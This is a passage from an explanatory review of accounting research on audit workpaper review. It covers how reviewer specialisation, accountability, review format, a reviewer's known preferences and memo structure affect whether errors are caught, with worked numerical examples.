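In Bamber and Ramsay's experiment, reviewers who specialised got worse. Even if they had been somewhat better at finding their own kind of error, dividing the work might not have helped, because only one person would have looked for each error. Suppose a senior who checks everything finds 60% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual ones, a manager does the reverse, and their misses are independent. Together they find 72% of each kind. If they divide the work strictly, each must find more than 72% of the errors in their own specialty for the firm to catch more of both kinds.

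Habit may partly explain the result. If most reviewers were used to checking everything, the specialised group was following an unfamiliar instruction and might have improved with training. The groups were also small, averaging fewer than 20 people, because the 74 participants were split by both rank and instruction. Bamber and Ramsay conclude only that specialisation won't automatically make review more effective, and that firms may need to rethink their guidance and training.

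Reviewers may divide the work even without instructions. In *A field based analysis of audit workpaper review*, seniors and managers believed that different reviewers focused on substantially different things. An informal division could be worse than a planned one. If a senior assumes that the manager will check the reasoning, and the manager assumes that the senior already has, both can sign a workpaper whose reasoning nobody has checked.

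Bamber and Ramsay also found that the combined reviews of seniors and managers were more effective than those of either rank alone, and concluded that this showed the benefits of hierarchical review. If combining two reviews means pooling the errors each person found, part of the improvement is automatic, because a pair can't find fewer errors than its better member. To show that hierarchy helps, and not just a second reviewer, an experiment has to compare a mixed-rank pair with two people of the same rank, as Harding and Trotman did.

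### Reviewing in sequence

In a real firm, the manager knows that a senior has already reviewed the file and reads what the senior wrote. Researchers who pool separate reviews to form "nominal" teams leave this out, so Owhoso and colleagues compared nominal teams of seniors and managers with real ones. When they worked within their industry specialisation, seniors and managers in the nominal teams each found errors that the other had missed. The real teams found fewer mechanical errors than the nominal teams but did as well on conceptual ones.

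So contact between the reviewers reduced the benefit of having two people, but only for mechanical errors, probably because managers assumed the senior had checked the figures. Suppose a senior working alone finds six of ten mechanical errors, and a manager working alone finds three, one of which the senior missed. Counted together as a nominal team, they find seven. If the manager in a real team skips the arithmetic because the senior has done it, the team finds six. Managers may see conceptual errors as their own responsibility, which would explain why the real teams did no worse on those.

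Other explanations fit the same totals. The seniors may have worked less carefully because they knew a manager would follow, or the managers may have overruled some of the seniors' correct objections. A firm would need a different remedy for each explanation. It could tell managers to check a sample of the figures themselves, hold seniors responsible for what managers find, or require a written reason before anyone dismisses an objection. To choose the right remedy, the firm would have to record what the senior and the manager each found before they had any contact.

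Auditors working outside their industry specialisation did poorly in general, and real teams did worse than nominal teams on both kinds of error. The result doesn't establish why, but reviewers may be more willing to rely on each other when the work is unfamiliar. It is still evidence against adding a layer of review when a team doesn't know its client's industry. The added reviewer may know no more than the others, and may contribute less after reading their conclusions.

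### Whether an extra layer makes people slacken

Psychologists have long studied "social loafing", in which people put in less effort when they share responsibility for a result. Economists have studied the same problem through incentives. *Second Partner Review* (Matsumura and Tucker, 1995) models the second partner's check mathematically, and *Second-Partner Review* (Tucker and Matsumura, 1997) reports a follow-up experiment. Participants in economics experiments usually make choices for money under rules that imitate a model, so researchers can set the cost of effort and the penalty for a missed error, which are hard to observe in a firm. But the payments may not capture what makes auditors careful in practice, such as professional pride or fear of a colleague's opinion.

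Adding a second partner can give the first less reason to be careful. Suppose an error that leaves the firm has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the first partner $100,000. With no second partner, missing an error costs the first partner $5,000 on average. If a second partner catches half of what the first misses, that average falls to $2,500.

But being corrected by a colleague also hurts the first partner's pay and reputation. If that harm is equivalent to losing $8,000, the expected cost of a miss becomes half of $5,000 plus half of $8,000, or $6,500, and the second review gives the first partner more reason to be careful than before. If the harm is equivalent to only $1,000, the expected cost is $3,000, and the first partner still has reason to slacken. In general, the added review strengthens the incentive to be careful only if the harm from being corrected is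 greater than the average loss from an error that leaves the firm. That average can be small, because most such errors may never come to light. Whether people slacken may therefore depend on whether the firm records the second reviewer's findings and holds the first reviewer responsible for them.

A second review would still help if the reviewers slackened somewhat. Suppose a senior working alone finds 50% of the errors, and a manager then finds 30% of the rest, as in the earlier example with correlated misses. Together they find 65%. If the manager still finds 30% of what the senior misses, the senior's rate would have to fall below about 29% before the two together found fewer errors than the senior did alone. The danger is greater if both rely on each other. If the senior's rate falls to 40% and the manager finds only 20% of the rest, together they find 52%, barely more than the senior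 found alone.

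## How expecting review changes the preparer's work

Review can improve a workpaper before a reviewer opens it. Knowing that a senior will read the search for unrecorded liabilities and ask questions about it, Sam may check the invoices a second time. The recognition that some of the gain from review comes from the preparer rather than the reviewer dates to the 1990s, according to *The Impact of Audit Review and Related Accountability on Auditor Performance* (Hegazy and Kamareldawla, 2024). Researchers call the cause accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's work to someone else.

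Researchers usually study how expecting review changes a preparer's work by giving participants the preparer's role. They tell some participants to expect a review and others that their answers will stay anonymous, then compare the two groups' work.

### Why preparers work harder

Many of these studies start from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's theory that people want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. In an audit firm, pay is also at stake. Lord (1992) pointed out that auditors may get a poor evaluation and eventually lose money if their reviewers disagree with them, and may gain if the partners support them.

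Suppose an extra hour of checking would lower the chance of an error in Sam's workpaper from 20% to 10%, and Sam values the hour at $30. If someone finds an error, the embarrassment and the worse appraisal cost Sam the equivalent of $800. Without review, there may be a 2% chance that anyone ever traces an error back to Sam. The extra hour then saves Sam 10% × 2% × $800, or $1.60, so Sam goes home. If a reviewer finds half of all errors, the hour saves Sam $40, and Sam does the checking. In general, extra work is worthwhile for the preparer if

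Δ × d × L > c

where Δ is the fall in the chance of an error, d is the chance that the reviewer finds it, L is what being found out costs the preparer, and c is the cost of the work.

A firm can raise d by reviewing more closely, and L by basing appraisals on what reviewers find. Neither helps if Δ is zero. If Sam doesn't know that shipping terms can decide which year a purchase belongs to, another hour with the invoices won't prevent that mistake. The value of d also differs between errors, so preparers have most reason to prevent the errors they think the reviewer will notice. A preparer who mostly gets notes about documentation may spend the extra hour on documentation.

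The formula doesn't account for anxiety. Ashton (1990) argued that pressure can improve performance, but that very strong pressure can worsen it by causing anxiety, especially when the task is hard and feedback shows that the person is doing badly.

### Early evidence

Johnson and Kaplan (1991) tested 101 auditors from one large firm. Those in the accountable group had to write down their reasons, knew a partner would review them, and had to defend their judgments in a small group session. They agreed with one another more than the control group did and had better self-insight, meaning they described more accurately how they had weighed the evidence. Self-insight is useful in an audit because a reviewer relies on the preparer's written reasons. But auditors can agree with one another and understand their own reasoning and still be wrong, so the result doesn't show that their judgments were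 more accurate.

Tan (1995) studied auditors who had worked on the same client before, which can lead people to favour evidence that fits the view they already hold. Tan measured this bias through the auditors' memory for different types of evidence and their assessment of the client's current financial condition, and found that the bias was smaller when they knew someone would review their work. Reducing this bias could be more valuable than the better memory for contrary evidence that Libby and Trotman found in reviewers, because a preparer who pays attention to contrary evidence can put it in the file.

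These experiments varied in how much pressure they put on participants. Ashton asked participants to document their reasons but did not tell them to expect a review. Tan and Kao (1999) told participants that partners would review their answers but did not explicitly require them to justify their decisions. Glover (1997) did both, and Johnson and Kaplan added the group session. If one experiment finds an effect and another doesn't, the difference may come from how accountable the participants felt.

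The usual comparison with anonymous auditors also has little to do with the choices a firm faces. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) points out that preparers in practice typically know that someone will review their work and how. Comparing review with anonymity shows what a firm would lose by abolishing review, but not what it would gain by adding a third reviewer to the two Sam already expects.

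### Biases that more effort doesn't remove

Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, divided biases into two kinds to predict when accountability would help. Strategic biases occur when people put in less effort because they don't think more accuracy is worth it. Accountability makes accuracy more valuable to them, so it should reduce these biases. Data-related biases come from the way people use what they know or have in front of them. Accountability doesn't change a person's knowledge, memory or information, so it should have little effect on these biases.

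Her example of a strategic bias was recency, the tendency to give too much weight to the last evidence read. She tested for it in 58 executive MBA students and 171 auditors. The students showed recency unless they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their judgments. The auditors showed none in either case.

Her example of a data-related bias was the curse of knowledge, which is the difficulty of judging what someone without your knowledge would think. For instance, an auditor who knows that a client later went bankrupt may overestimate how clearly the earlier accounts pointed to it. Accountability did not reduce this bias in students or auditors. The same bias could affect documentation. Sam has read every invoice and may overestimate how much a reviewer can work out from a short table, and trying harder won't necessarily help Sam see what is missing.

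Kennedy made her predictions before testing them, so she avoided the circular argument of calling a bias strategic because accountability removed it. But she tested only one bias of each kind. Her evidence that accountability removes recency also comes entirely from the students, because the auditors showed no recency.

She suspected that auditors had carried over careful habits from a job in which someone always reviews them. Later work makes it doubtful that this is the full explanation. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self-review*, found recency when staff auditors judged whether a client could stay in business, even though their work is reviewed as much as anyone's. Experience may matter more than the habit of being reviewed, since Messier and Tubbs found that experience reduced recency in auditors' own judgments. Ashton and Kennedy also found that a simple self-review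 technique removed the bias, so a firm may be able to get this particular benefit by having preparers go over their own evidence again, which costs less than a reviewer's time.

### Knowledge and ability

Even when more effort could improve the work, the preparer needs the knowledge and ability to make it better. Tan and Kao gave 105 auditors from two large firms three tasks of increasing complexity, and measured their technical knowledge and problem-solving ability. Expecting review made no difference on the simple task. It helped auditors who had the relevant knowledge on the moderately complex task, but helped only those who had both the knowledge and strong problem-solving ability on the most complex one.

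This fits the formula well. An easy task leaves little room for improvement, so Δ is small for everyone. On a hard task, Δ is large for an expert but close to zero for a beginner, who may spend the extra hour repeating the same mistake.

Tan, Ng and Mak (2002) analysed the same auditors in a different way. High-knowledge auditors who expected review maintained their performance as the tasks became harder, while the performance of those who did not expect it fell. So knowledge without accountability wasn't enough to maintain performance either. Because the two papers use the same participants, they are not independent confirmations.

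Accountability helps firms least with the work that most needs help. Knowing that a strict manager will review the work probably won't make a new auditor do much better on an unfamiliar and complex account. The firm has to train the auditor, give the account to someone else, or rely on the manager to find the errors, though reviewers usually miss many of them.

### How much the preparer has to explain

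DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor (2006) ran an experiment comparing several strengths of accountability. They asked 167 auditors from five firms to judge materiality, the size at which a misstatement would matter to people who use the accounts. Some auditors were anonymous, some expected a review, some had to justify their judgments, and some expected feedback on them. Those who had to justify their judgments or expected feedback made more cautious judgments than those who were anonymous or expected only a review. Their judgments also varied less between auditors.

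Auditors under stronger accountability pressure put in more effort. They spent longer on the task, wrote longer explanations and gave more consideration to qualitative factors, such as whether a small misstatement turns a loss into a profit. It therefore matters whether a preparer expects to explain the decision or expects the reviewer to sign off without comment.

But materiality judgments can't be checked against a known correct answer. If Sam's team lowered its tolerable error from $150,000 to $100,000, it would have to do more testing and might catch a misstatement it would otherwise have accepted. It might also spend the extra time on differences no investor would care about. DeZoort and colleagues' results show that accountable auditors were more careful and agreed more with each other, but they don't show whether those auditors were closer to the right threshold.

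The kind of explanation a preparer has to give may matter as much as the pressure to give one. *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance* (Duh, Lin and Liao, 2016) distinguishes process accountability, which is having to justify how one reached a decision, from outcome accountability, which is having to justify the decision itself. A manager could ask Sam how Sam chose which payments to test, or could ask whether $194,318 is the right total, which would encourage Sam to defend the number.

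In Kim and Trotman (2015), 32 students and 31 auditors were more sceptical when they expected to justify their process than when they expected to justify their final judgment. The difference was larger in the less experienced group. Phang and Fargher (2019) asked auditors to evaluate an event that occurred after the client's year end. Requiring them to justify their process reduced the influence of a position they had already taken, while requiring them to justify the decision did not have the same effect. A firm could apply these results cheaply by changing what reviewers ask about, without adding reviewers.

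### Review in person and by e-mail

Now that audit files are electronic, a manager can review Sam's work from another city and send notes by e-mail. Brazel and colleagues compared preparers who expected a face-to-face review, an electronic review, or no review. The task was a going-concern assessment, a judgment about whether a client can stay in business.

The preparers who expected to meet their reviewer felt more accountable and made better judgments than either of the other groups. They relied less on the previous year's workpapers, whose answers are easy to copy, but they also took longer. Those who expected electronic review generally did not differ from those who expected no review.

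This last result doesn't prove that electronic review has no effect. The experiment was also run when electronic review was fairly new, and auditors who have used it for their whole careers may take it more seriously. A plausible reason for the difference is that Sam has to answer unexpected questions at once in a meeting, but can look things up before answering an e-mail, and so has less need to prepare for every question beforehand. If that is the reason, a video call should work more like a meeting than like an e-mail, even though the reviewer is just as far away as with e-mail.

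In *The Effects of Audit Review Format on Review Team Judgments*, Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2009) tested whether a good reviewer can make up for a less careful preparer. They gave reviewers workpapers that real preparers had written while expecting one form of review or the other. The form the preparer expected affected the quality of the reviewer's own judgment.

They attribute this to a gap between how good the documentation was and how good the reviewer thought it was. Suppose Sam expects review notes by e-mail and doesn't record the reason for assigning a consulting bill to a particular year. An expert who knew what was missing would rate the workpaper 5 out of 10, but the manager sees a tidy table, rates it 8, and relies on it accordingly. With electronic review, reviewers generally had to recognise and make up for more poor documentation, and their judgments were often worse as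 a result.

An earlier conference version of the study, *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, claimed that reviewers were "unable to recognize and compensate for" the weaker documentation. The published version tested two alternative statistical models of the path from preparer to reviewer and reports only that the burden on reviewers was greater. Even this weaker claim is a problem for a firm that counts the preparer's care and the reviewer's check as separate safeguards, because a change in the form of review can weaken both at once.

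Electronic review may have one advantage. Duh and colleagues found that it made preparers' search for evidence less slanted towards what they knew their supervisor preferred, although it did not make their judgments any less slanted.

In Payne, Ramsay and Bamber (2010), preparers who expected to discuss their work in an interactive review examined the evidence on a client's receivables more thoroughly than preparers who expected written notes, and were better at spotting a warning sign of fraud. Carrasco adds that the preparers who expected a discussion did better on the procedures that bear on the conclusion. Like Brazel and colleagues' result, this suggests that preparers respond to the prospect of live questions. A manager could apply this with little effort by picking a few workpapers without warning and asking their preparers to explain them in person.

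### Working beside a senior colleague

Having a senior colleague in the room may make people more careful, even if that colleague will not review the work. In Carrasco's experiment, students who shared a room with someone playing a manager found an average of 1.30 of the eight errors, compared with 0.76 for students who worked alone. Most of the difference was in mechanical errors, and the difference in conceptual errors was not statistically significant.

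Carrasco attributes the students' greater concentration to social facilitation, in which people learn to associate the presence of others with being evaluated. To separate this effect from accountability, she excluded one student who answered incorrectly when asked whether the person who would review the work had been in the room.

Concentrating can help someone notice a debit and credit in the wrong places, but it doesn't give a student the knowledge to classify a bond. This agrees with the findings of Kennedy and of Tan and Kao, but the support is weak because Carrasco measured the students' performance only while they were reviewing someone else's work. She did not test whether having a manager in the room makes people prepare workpapers better.

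The reviewer's employer can matter too. In a joint audit, two firms audit the same client together. Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander (2019) found that auditors who expected review by a partner in their own firm were more sceptical of a client's claim that it could stay in business than auditors who expected either review by a partner in the other firm or no review. One explanation is that only the partner in their own firm can affect their careers. The study had just 47 participants in three groups, so the comparison needs repeating.

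### Caution and paperwork

Preparers who expect to be held accountable can protect themselves without reaching more accurate conclusions. Koonce, Anderson and Marchant (1995) found that auditors who expected a review wrote down more justifications than those who did not, but of the same types. The reviewer then has more to read, may learn little new from it, and could have less attention left for finding errors.

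In Glover's experiment, accountability also increased visible effort without significantly improving judgment. He studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. For example, an auditor with strong evidence of a problem may become less worried after reading several unrelated facts. Among 156 auditors, those held accountable wrote more notes, but accountability made no significant difference to this bias.

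Accountability also tends to make auditors more cautious. Lord found that auditors who answered to a partner whose views they didn't know were more likely to favour a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for a stated problem. Hoffman and Patton (1997) found that accountable auditors judged the risk of fraud to be higher. The added caution is an improvement if auditors are otherwise too lenient, but a qualified opinion on sound accounts is a costly false alarm.

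Asare, Trompeter and Wright (2000) asked 91 auditors to investigate an unexpected figure in a client's accounts. Auditors who expected review performed better. They did more testing and considered more possible causes, though they did not test each cause in more depth. They also spent more of their effort on possible errors and less on innocent explanations. The task rewarded a wider search, which a competent auditor can choose to do. Accountability probably helps more with such tasks than with judgments where the auditor already has all the evidence.

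More accountability does not always produce more caution. Cianci and colleagues (2017) studied 93 audit partners and found that those who would be named in the audit report, by disclosure or by signature, made more aggressive judgments about how far a client should write down its inventory. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of commitment to the profession and the public. One experiment on one accounting question can't settle whether attaching a name to a decision makes the person more careful.

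Bagley (2010) found that auditors who answered to several superiors felt more anxious and unhappy than those who answered to one, and that such feelings can harm performance on simple tasks. A firm therefore can't assume that two superiors will motivate a preparer twice as much as one. The auditors with several superiors also knew what those superiors preferred, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to the number of superiors alone.

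Peecher, Solomon and Trotman (2013) argue more broadly that auditors' current accountabilities probably encourage them to work at or slightly above the level needed to avoid sanctions. Once an auditor has done enough to make a penalty unlikely, L in the formula falls to almost nothing, and the auditor has little reason to keep improving the work.

### A recent test in Egypt

Hegazy and Kamareldawla ran their experiment in late 2023 with 50 audit seniors from one internationally affiliated firm in Egypt. They wanted to know whether accountability also works where regulators and firms rarely punish poor audits. The 24 seniors in the review group wrote their names on their booklets and learned that partners would evaluate their judgments and might ask them to explain. The other 26 stayed anonymous. Everyone read a case based on a real client, rated the risk from five weaknesses in the client's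 controls and the fraud risk of eight misstatements, and chose a type of audit report for each misstatement.

The seniors who expected review rated their sense of responsibility at 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.4 in the other group. But their judgments did not differ significantly from the other group's on any of the 21 questions. They were not consistently more cautious, choosing slightly stricter audit reports for seven of the eight misstatements but giving lower risk ratings to four of the five control weaknesses.

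Hegazy and Kamareldawla compared both groups' answers with an expert's and saw some sign that expecting review helped. The review group differed significantly from the expert on two of the five questions about control weaknesses, while the anonymous group differed on all five. This is weak evidence, because a group whose answers are widely scattered is less likely to differ significantly from any benchmark. The review group's ratings of the lack of detailed organisation charts, for example, had about twice the standard deviation of the anonymous group's. On fraud risk, the anonymous group matched the expert on one more question than the review group did.

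The researchers suggest that accountability had so little effect because enforcement in Egypt is weak. They add that the risk ratings may have been too simple for accountability to matter, and that seniors don't normally decide which report to issue. The small sample is another possible explanation. With groups of 24 and 26, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect. Because all the participants were Egyptian seniors from one firm, the experiment can't separate the effect of the country's enforcement from that of the firm or the task.

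The results show that people can feel much more accountable without making noticeably different judgments. The experiment did not measure effort, so the seniors may not have worked harder, or they may have worked harder without any benefit. Timing them and recording which evidence they consulted would show which happened.

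## How workpapers are shaped to suit the reviewer

Preparers who expect review put some of their effort into shaping the workpaper to suit or persuade its reviewer, which researchers call stylization. For example, a preparer who knows that one manager wants every invoice listed and another wants a single page with the answer at the top may write differently for each.

In Rich, Solomon and Trotman's (1997) account of the review process, a preparer wants the reviewer's approval and keeps the reviewer in mind when deciding what evidence to gather, what to record and how to present it. The reviewer knows this and tries to correct for it. Once satisfied, the reviewer becomes a preparer for the next level up, with the same reasons to present the work well. A manager who has approved Sam's conclusion will have to defend it to the partner, so both Sam and the manager want the partner to accept it.

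### What preparers change

A reviewer can undo some of these choices more easily than others. If Sam records every fact but puts the awkward ones in the last paragraph, a patient reviewer can still weigh them properly. If Sam leaves them out, the reviewer has to think to ask about them. If Sam never looked for them, nobody on the team knows them, and finding them takes more testing.

Much stylization is harmless. Putting the conclusion first, or using the manager's favourite table layout, saves the reader time and doesn't change the evidence. Some stylization improves the audit, as when Sam collects delivery notes because this manager always asks when the goods arrived. Stylization becomes harmful, whatever the preparer intends, when it would lead a careful reader to a different conclusion or keep the reader from noticing a problem. A preparer who drops a doubtful invoice only to keep the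 workpaper to the single page the manager likes still leaves the manager unaware of it.

The seniors and managers in *A field based analysis of audit workpaper review* said they adapted both the presentation and the content of their workpapers to suit different reviewers. Changing the content can be harmless too (Sam's delivery notes are an example), but it gives preparers more room to mislead than changing the layout does. The same auditors were less aware of their own preparers stylizing workpapers for them. Since the seniors said they stylized, some of the managers were probably missing it. But the evidence is self-reported, so it doesn't show how often stylization led to a wrong conclusion.

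Reviewers also teach preparers to write to suit them by leaving notes about personal preferences and style. Many auditors in Kindy and Udeh's survey had received such notes. After a few of them, a sensible preparer will adopt the reviewer's preferred style without being asked.

### When the preparer knows what the reviewer thinks

Knowing the reviewer's preferred answer can affect an audit more than knowing their preferred layout. *The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions* (Peecher, 1996) found that a reviewer's attitude to the client influenced how auditors judged the client's explanations for unusual changes in its accounts.

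Peecher had explored the mechanism in his dissertation, *Consequentiality, justification and auditors' decision processes* (1994), with one experiment on auditing students and another on auditors with two to seven years' experience. All participants signed their answers and knew someone would follow up. The reviewer's preference affected how readily they accepted the client's explanation, how far they looked for other causes, and how much they relied on questions that would only confirm what they already suspected. The size of these effects depended on what participants knew about the client and whether they had to list alternative explanations. A firm may therefore be able to weaken the influence of a reviewer's preference by changing the task.

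Knowing a reviewer's preference can also lead preparers to gather less evidence. Turner (2001), in *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy*, had auditors check whether a client's customers were likely to pay what they owed. Some answered to a reviewer who was concerned about staff spending time looking for evidence against the client's explanations. These auditors examined fewer pieces of evidence, and followed the client's suggestions more closely, than auditors whose reviewer was sceptical or had no known preference. A manager who expresses this concern may only want to save hours, but will then receive a workpaper with less contrary evidence and could take this as a sign that the client was right.

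Sceptical reviewers influence preparers too. In Duh and colleagues' experiment, auditors who expected a face-to-face review looked for more evidence against the client's explanation when their supervisor was sceptical than when the supervisor trusted the client. A firm probably can't stop preparers from responding to what their managers want, but it can influence what managers tell them.

The effect also depends on when preparers learn the reviewer's view. Some firms have moved towards "real-time" review, in which supervisors comment during the work, so preparers learn their supervisors' views earlier. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, Wilks (2002) asked auditors to judge whether a client could stay in business. One group learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and the other learned it afterwards. Those who learned it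 first rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments were closer to it.

Both groups knew the partner's view before giving their final judgment, so if auditors agreed with partners only to please them, the timing should have made little difference. Wilks attributes the difference to predecisional distortion, in which people interpret new evidence to fit an answer they already lean towards. An auditor who does this can sincerely report that the evidence supports the partner. In a second experiment, auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors but did not expect learning the supervisor's view earlier to increase that agreement, and reviewers who don't know about this effect have no reason to correct for it.

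Holding auditors accountable doesn't seem to prevent this distortion. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports that both groups distorted evidence substantially, though auditors did so less than salespeople. Accountability similar to a supervisor's review reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors. A partner who wants the preparer's independent reading of the evidence would do better to withhold their own view until the preparer has written that reading down.

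For a doctoral thesis, *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion by auditors*, Kim tested auditors from one of the four largest firms in Australia and South Korea. They distorted evidence towards a superior's view but not towards other colleagues' views. Kim also found less distortion in South Korea, although its culture puts more emphasis on hierarchy. Interviews suggested that the South Korean auditors thought their supervisors less expert, so Kim's second study varied what participants knew about the supervisor's expertise. The distortion was strongest when the supervisor was clearly an expert and disappeared when there was reason to doubt that expertise. Kim and Harding (2017) later published work on this question in *The effect of a superior's perceived expertise on the predecisional distortion of evidence by auditors*.

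Kim concludes that the distortion may do less harm than researchers had thought, and may make audits more efficient. This is reasonable for the preparer's own answer, because an expert's opinion is useful evidence, but the distortion makes agreement between preparer and reviewer less informative. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the partner's first view is right 80% of the time, and Sam is right 70% of the time when working independently. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are right about 90% of the time when they agree. If Sam adopts the partner's view half the time, Sam's accuracy rises to 75%, but an agreed answer is right only 84% of the time. If Sam always adopts it, an agreed answer is right 80% of the time, the same as the partner alone, and the file would look much the same in all three cases.

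Supervisors can also bias their own judgments by coaching the subordinates whose work they review. Peecher and colleagues (2010) studied audit teams in which some supervisors coached a subordinate's judgment before reviewing it and settling the team's answer. The supervisors had either a weaker or a stronger wish to reach the client's preferred conclusion. Coaching changed what the subordinates submitted, and the supervisors then used these submissions in their own judgments. It also biased the supervisors' final judgments directly, beyond the effects of the subordinates' submissions and the supervisors' wish to please the client. Supervisors who thought they knew much more than their subordinates were less biased. Auditors in a second experiment expected this knowledge advantage to reduce the bias, but did not realise that coaching would increase it.

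This is compatible with the link between coaching and error detection in *Coaching Today's Auditors*. Reviewers in that experiment wrote coaching notes on a finished workpaper, and explaining a mistake to Sam might help a reviewer see it. In the later bias experiment, however, supervisors influenced the judgment they were about to review. A manager can teach Sam how to test a receivable without hinting at what the answer should be.

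### The same evidence in two memos

Suppose a customer owes Sam's client $600,000, and Sam has to judge whether the customer will pay. Sam has six pieces of evidence and concludes that the customer will pay. The table shows how Sam might present the evidence in a one-sided memo and in a balanced one.

| What Sam knows | One-sided memo | Balanced memo |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirmed in writing that it owes the money | Included | Listed in favour |
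| The customer paid $90,000 in January | Included | Listed in favour |
| The client's finance director said that the customer had a new bank loan | Written as "The customer has new financing" | Listed in favour |
| The customer now takes 75 days to pay, up from 30 | Left out | Listed against |
| A newspaper reported that the customer had closed one of its two factories | Left out | Listed against |
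| The customer declined to share its latest accounts | Left out | Listed against |

A manager who reads only the one-sided memo sees three good reasons and no sign that anything is missing. The memo leaves out that the customer is paying later, has closed a factory and won't show its accounts. It also doesn't disclose that the claim of "new financing" comes from a remark by the client's finance director, who would probably like the debt to stay in the accounts at full value.

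With the balanced memo, the manager learns all six facts but may think the decision was close because there are three on each side. The favourable evidence is weaker than it looks, because the written confirmation shows only that the customer agrees it owes the money, not that it can pay, and the January payment covers only 15% of the debt. The manager can at least ask why Sam decided that the money was collectible when half the evidence pointed the other way. But neither memo shows what Sam didn't look for, such as a credit agency report.

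A balanced memo can also become one-sided when the manager summarizes it for the partner. If the manager accepts Sam's conclusion, the summary might read: "Collectible. Payments have slowed, but the customer confirmed the balance and has new financing." The partner now has something close to the one-sided memo, even though Sam wrote the balanced one. A rule that requires balanced memos will protect the partner only if it also applies to the manager's summary.

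### How the write-up affects the reviewer

A preparer can produce a slanted file in good faith. *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998) describes two experiments on judging whether a client could stay in business. An audit senior made an initial decision and then documented the evidence, which a partner used to make the final decision. The seniors' decisions biased which evidence they later recognised, and the order in which they arranged the evidence affected the partners' decisions. *The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation and on partners' decisions* (Ricchiute, 1999) covers the same sequence. As a precaution, seniors could write down the evidence before they decide, while they have less reason to remember one side better.

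Kent, Arnold and Schmee concluded that partners' final decisions about risk can depend on the communication format a firm uses and on how much partners seek consensus with their staff. A preparer's reasons might also affect which explanations a reviewer thinks of, as a superior's suggestion did in Church and Schneider's experiment. Yip-Ow and Tan (2000) studied this question in *Effects of the preparer's justification on the reviewer's hypothesis generation and judgment in analytical procedures*.

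Even a preparer's feelings about a client's employee can influence the reviewer. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes research in which reviewers could make widely different recommendations depending on whether they learned that the preparer had found the client's controller, the head of its accounting department, "extremely pleasant" or "extremely unpleasant, arrogant and condescending". Rudeness is poor evidence about whether a figure is right, though it may be a slight reason for extra care, since a rude controller might be hiding something.

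Firms can try to limit these effects by prescribing what a memo must contain. In *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers*, Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) compared three forms. In a supporting memo, auditors give the evidence for their conclusion; in a balanced memo, the important evidence on both sides; and in a component memo, the important evidence on both sides of each part of the task. The auditors assessed a client's control environment, meaning the attitudes and organisation on which its internal checks depend, in a case drawn from a real client that had experienced fraud.

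Auditors who wrote a component memo, the format that looks the most thorough, were the most confident that the client's control environment would prevent fraud. The researchers argue that a company can have more good features than bad ones even when someone is committing fraud, so auditors who have to write about every part of the company write mostly about its good features.

Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis tested the three forms again in *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors’ Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses*, with 54 preparers, mostly seniors, and 54 reviewers, mostly managers. The updated case contained 126 pieces of evidence. After writing their memos, the preparers rated ten features of the client. Experts considered four of these serious weaknesses, including poor protection of assets and letting one person do jobs that should be separate. Each reviewer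 then read one preparer's memo and ratings and rated the same features. Ratings ran from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely), so a lower rating for a weakness was better.

| Average | Supporting memo | Balanced memo | Component memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence recorded | 21.0 | 27.9 | 51.9 |
| Favourable pieces among these | 7.9 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
| Preparers' rating of the four weaknesses | 3.89 | 3.94 | 5.61 |
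| Reviewers' rating of the four weaknesses | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.60 |

The preparers who wrote component memos recorded more unfavourable evidence than the other groups, about 18 pieces on average compared with 13, assuming that all the evidence not classed as favourable was unfavourable. Yet they rated the client's weaknesses as less serious, and their ratings were further from the experts'. This resembles the dilution effect that Glover studied, because the weaknesses seem to have counted for less among so much reassuring evidence. All three groups rated the client's six strengths similarly, so general optimism doesn't explain the difference.

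The supporting memos, though one-sided, worked about as well as the balanced ones, probably because most of these preparers saw the client's problems and so chose mostly unfavourable evidence to support their view. A preparer who had wrongly concluded that all was well could have filled a supporting memo with reassuring facts, as Sam did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that supporting memos are safe when the preparer has missed the problem.

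The PCAOB's documentation standard requires auditors to record relevant information that is inconsistent with their conclusions. Sam's one-sided memo would break this rule, but a component memo can satisfy it and still lead its author to underrate the weaknesses. It might help if the preparer started with the few facts most likely to make the conclusion wrong.

### Whether reviewers can correct for it

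Reviewers notice some slanted writing. Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented in Audit Workpapers?*, gave auditors a memo whose preparer had concluded either that a major customer would pay its debt or that it would not. Some memos presented the evidence neutrally, while others emphasised whatever supported the preparer's conclusion and played down the rest. Reviewers relied less on the preparer's conclusion when the memo was slanted.

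A manager who suspects that Sam's memo is slanted may rely less on its conclusion, but still has to find out whether the conclusion is wrong. Suspicion might lead the manager to waste time on a correct conclusion or change it. If the conclusion is wrong, the manager has to find the evidence against it. That is easier when Sam has played the evidence down than when Sam has left it out, because an omission may give the manager nothing to be suspicious of. A preparer who understood this and wanted to mislead would write in a neutral tone and leave out the worst facts.

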